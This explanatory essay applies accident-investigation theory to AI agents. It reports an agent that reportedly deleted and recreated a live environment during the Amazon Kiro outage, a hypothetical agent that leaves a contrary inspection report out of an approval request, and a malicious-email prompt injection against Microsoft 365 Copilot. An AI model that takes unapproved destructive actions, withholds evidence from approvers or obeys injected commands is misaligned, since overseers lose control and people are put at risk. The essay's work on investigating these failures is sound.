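In *Human error*, a paper on medical accidents, Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of thinking about mistakes. The person approach attributes them to failings such as carelessness and forgetfulness. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes and looks at "how and why the defences failed". Reason supports the system approach by arguing that the same circumstances tend to produce similar errors, whoever is involved.

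Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the hazard, such as the manager's approval. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and senior managers created earlier, sometimes years before. The latent conditions in the block of flats include the permission that lets one click silence a gas alarm and the lack of a second source of information. The company could have found and fixed these before the accident, but nobody could have predicted which request a busy manager would wrongly approve.

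Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, argues that human error is a symptom of failure and that an investigation should start with it rather than end there. The same is true of "AI error". If an investigator reports only that the agent left out a document, and not why, the developer may fix that one omission but leave in place the cause, which will produce others.

Reason also recommends a just culture, in which people share an understanding of which actions deserve blame and can therefore report honest mistakes without fear. Dekker doubts that an organisation can settle in advance which actions deserve blame, because deciding whether someone was negligent means judging what was normal and reasonable, and a lot depends on who makes that judgement. In one of Dekker's examples, three patients died during or soon after operations by a British surgeon who had moved to New Zealand,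 and prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. But the deaths could also have resulted from two problems that punishing the surgeon would not fix: poor checks on surgeons' skills, and a hospital that, according to the surgeon, provided only medical students to help with operations.

The main objection to blame-free inquiries is that they can hide what individuals did wrong. Parker and Davies (2020) raise this objection about Britain's National Health Service in *No Blame No Gain?*, where they separate responsibility from blame. Professionals are responsible for a mistake if they could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to avoid it. Blame also implies a serious flaw in their character or motives, so a doctor responsible for an error might need to apologise or retrain without deserving punishment. Foresight and control are matters of degree, so a senior doctor may bear more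 responsibility than a junior one for the same decision.

This is a good standard for approvers. It clears the manager in version B, but not a manager in version E who had a clearly labelled report and the time and freedom to act on it. Calling version E a system failure on those facts would be as misleading as calling version B human error. Investigators should examine the system in every case, but they should also say when an individual could have known better and acted differently. Dekker accepts that people should still be accountable when they aren't blamed, but wants them to account for a mistake mainly by helping to fix what led to it.

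### What investigators need to know about the agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt these ideas to AI. They look for three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a misleading document.
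- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in how the agent handled the task. They can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

In version B, all four types of cognitive error could leave the manager with the same incomplete screen, but they need different remedies.

| Type of error | What might have happened to the inspection report | Possible remedy |
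|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent opened the report but missed the line saying the alarm worked. | Improve how the agent reads files. |
| Understanding | The agent treated the report as out of date because of a later alert. | Tell the agent how to weigh inspections against alerts. |
| Decision-making | The agent left the report out because it would delay approval. | Retrain the agent and stop rewarding approvals. |
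| Action | The agent tried to attach the report, but used the wrong command. | Correct the command and add a check that attachments arrive. |

An investigator then has to look for what led to the error, such as conflicting instructions to reduce false alarms and to report all the evidence, or training that rewarded approvals.

To tell these explanations apart, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, documentation of the system with enough access to rerun it, and details of the agent's tools. An incident report should give the agent's exact version, its tools, and any log entries that can be shared safely. Developers and deployers should keep the complete records in case investigators ask for them.

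Public information often lacks the detail needed to attribute harm. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public accounts whether the assistant had failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or had recognised this and complied anyway. Private records may not last long. When they wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements that nothing would be stored. Companies may also avoid keeping detailed records because they are unsure what liability the records could create.

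The framework concentrates on the agent and lists no factors about the person who approves an action. Investigators can fill this gap with the aviation system Ezell and colleagues describe, which classifies causes as unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and wider organisational influences. In version B, the approval was the unsafe act, and the eleven other requests waiting were one of the conditions. The analysis should also include the supervisors who set the manager's workload and the executives who chose to rely on a single source of information.

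### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, an outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

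Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one region. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

Both descriptions can be true. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. If it did, the outage required both the agent's decision to delete the environment and the permission that allowed it to do so.

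The two descriptions lead to different remedies. If the problem was access, Amazon should narrow permissions and require a second person to review changes. It introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. If the problem was the agent's choice, the developers should make it less likely to choose destructive solutions, or make it ask before deleting anything, whatever the engineer's permissions. If Amazon fixed only the access, reviewers would still have to catch the deletions the agent proposes, and changing only the agent would not stop engineers from making the same mistake by hand.

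Amazon says the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. That is a fair point about permissions, but using an agent may still have made the outage more likely. Finding out would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same access make destructive mistakes. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement gives no rates.

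The question came up again in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's website and app. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed it before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineering team's error had a broader impact than its systems should have allowed. The edit may have corrected a mistake or hidden an inconvenient finding, so an investigator would want both versions and the reason for the change.

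"User error" is also an odd defence here, because Amazon developed and deployed the agent, employed the engineer and controlled the permissions. Blaming the engineer instead of the agent only moves the fault within the company.

The Kiro outage was a failure of permissions. According to the published accounts, the agent could make the deletion without approval, so it had no approver to mislead. The case is a good reason to limit what agents can do alone, but it provides no evidence about how often they manipulate approvers.

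### Testing whether the steering mattered

When an agent has steered an approver, investigators need to know whether the approver would have agreed anyway. They can't rerun the manager's morning, but they can show the same request to two groups of similar people, with the suspect feature present for only one group. The approval rates then give an estimate of the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an approval would not have happened without the feature, given that both the feature and the approval occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give this formula, which is exact under two assumptions:

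probability of necessity = (approval rate with the feature − approval rate without it) ÷ approval rate with the feature

Hossain and colleagues' approval-screen study can illustrate the calculation. The suspect feature is the conventional prompt, with which people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests.

| Screen used for comparison | Unsafe requests approved | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
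| Exact action details | 43.3% | (55.0 − 43.3) ÷ 55.0 = 21% |
| Full chronological log | 32.5% | (55.0 − 32.5) ÷ 55.0 = 41% |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | (55.0 − 24.2) ÷ 55.0 = 56% |

A result of at least 50% is often interpreted as "more probable than not", according to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025). The conventional prompt would therefore meet the civil standard of proof when compared with the consequence screen, but not when compared with the log. The right comparison depends on what the company should have provided, which statistics can't determine. If a careful company would have shown its approvers the log, the log is the right comparison, even though a better screen existed. In version B, the alleged fault is leaving out the inspection report, so investigators should compare the original screen with the same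 screen plus the report.

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that the two groups don't differ in any other way that affects their approvals. Randomly assigning people to the groups largely ensures this.

The formula also assumes monotonicity, which here means that nobody who approves a request with the fuller screen would have refused it with the conventional prompt. But a long log might reassure someone who would have been suspicious of a bare request. If that explains 10 of the 39 unsafe approvals with the log, only 29 of the 66 approvals with the conventional prompt would have happened anyway, and the probability of necessity is 37 ÷ 66, or 56%, instead of 41%. Without the monotonicity assumption, the formula gives only a lower limit. The true figure could be anywhere from 41% to 100%, so a result of 41% doesn't show that the prompt probably made no difference.

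These figures are also estimates from small groups. A probability of 50% corresponds to a feature that doubles the approval rate, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used doubling as their test. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports the argument that courts should be stricter and require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above two. The approval rate with the conventional prompt was about 2.3 times the rate with the consequence screen. Treating every decision as independent gives an interval of about 1.6 to 3.2, so the 56% result would fail the stricter test. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each volunteer made several decisions.

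An average can also be wrong for a particular person. In a lawsuit invented by Tian and Pearl, Mr A chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not, so the formula gives only a 12.5% chance that the drug caused his death. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Together, the figures imply that everyone who would have died without the drug avoided it, so Mr A would have survived without it. The numbers are contrived, but investigators should likewise combine an experiment on approvers with the manager's own record, such as how often the manager requested an inspection when the evidence conflicted.

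### Why a pattern is better evidence than one approval

A single omission could be a slip. Suppose that over a year the building's agent retrieved 40 documents that contradicted its recommendations and 200 that supported them. If it left out 30 of the contrary documents (75%) but only 20 of the supporting ones (10%), random carelessness would be a poor explanation for the difference. If it left out about 75% of both, it probably just writes short summaries.

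Patterns also help investigators separate an approver's faults from their working conditions. If eight managers approve this kind of request at similar rates, replacing one will achieve little. If seven usually ask for an inspection and the eighth never does, investigators should check that all eight had similar workloads and then talk to the eighth.

The same version of the agent may be running in many buildings, so the company may see only one incident when the developer could see hundreds. This is one reason to include the exact version in every incident report. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is still no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

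Reporting laws may also miss much of the pattern. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. If a manager phones the inspector and discovers the missing report in time, there may be no incident to report, even though the agent behaved just as it did in version B. Investigators who study only accidents will overlook requests that managers refused and omissions that did no harm. They need a sample of all the agent's requests to calculate any useful rate.

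### Model findings for version B

Suppose the mock log shows investigators that the agent opened inspection report 212 and left it out of its request. They rerun the agent 20 times, and it leaves the report out 17 times. They also recruit 100 facilities managers who know nothing of the accident and randomly divide them into two groups of 50. In the group that sees the original request, 40 managers (80%) approve it. In the group that also sees the report, eight (16%) approve. The probability of necessity is (80 − 16) ÷ 80, or 80%, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 62%.

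The investigators also learn that two other customers had complained to the developer about missing reports and that the developer never told the company. They find no sign that the manager had seen the report elsewhere or had any reason to distrust the agent.

Audits and incident investigations should state cause, fault and remedy separately, because the manager was not at fault for giving an approval that helped cause the harm, and the person best able to fix a problem may not have created it. Their findings on fault are provisional, since a court might hear other evidence and would apply its own legal tests.

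| Part | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gas leaked, and the silent alarm gave the tenants no warning. | Gas readings and the alarm's record |
| Cause | The manager's approval switched off the alarm. The company's settings required no second check. | Oversight log and permission settings |
| Cause | The manager would probably have refused if the agent had included report 212. | Trial with 100 managers, and the manager's past requests for inspections |
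| Cause | The reason the agent left out the report is unknown. | The 20 reruns reproduced the omission but did not explain it. |
| Fault | The manager took reasonable care. | The screen showed nothing that contradicted the recommendation, and the manager opened the alert history. |
| Fault | The company should not have let one approval, based on one source, disable a gas alarm. | The danger was obvious and a second check would have cost little. |
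| Fault | The developer should have investigated the earlier complaints and warned its customers. | Complaints from two other customers |
| Remedy | The company should immediately require a second person to check the inspection records before anyone disables safety equipment. | This works even if the agent's fault remains unexplained. |
| Remedy | The developer should warn every customer using this version, and list all retrieved documents on the approval screen. | Other buildings may have the same problem. |
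| Remedy | An auditor should test the corrected agent with planted contrary reports before it handles safety equipment again, and repeat the test after every update. | A fix that works once may fail in a later version. |
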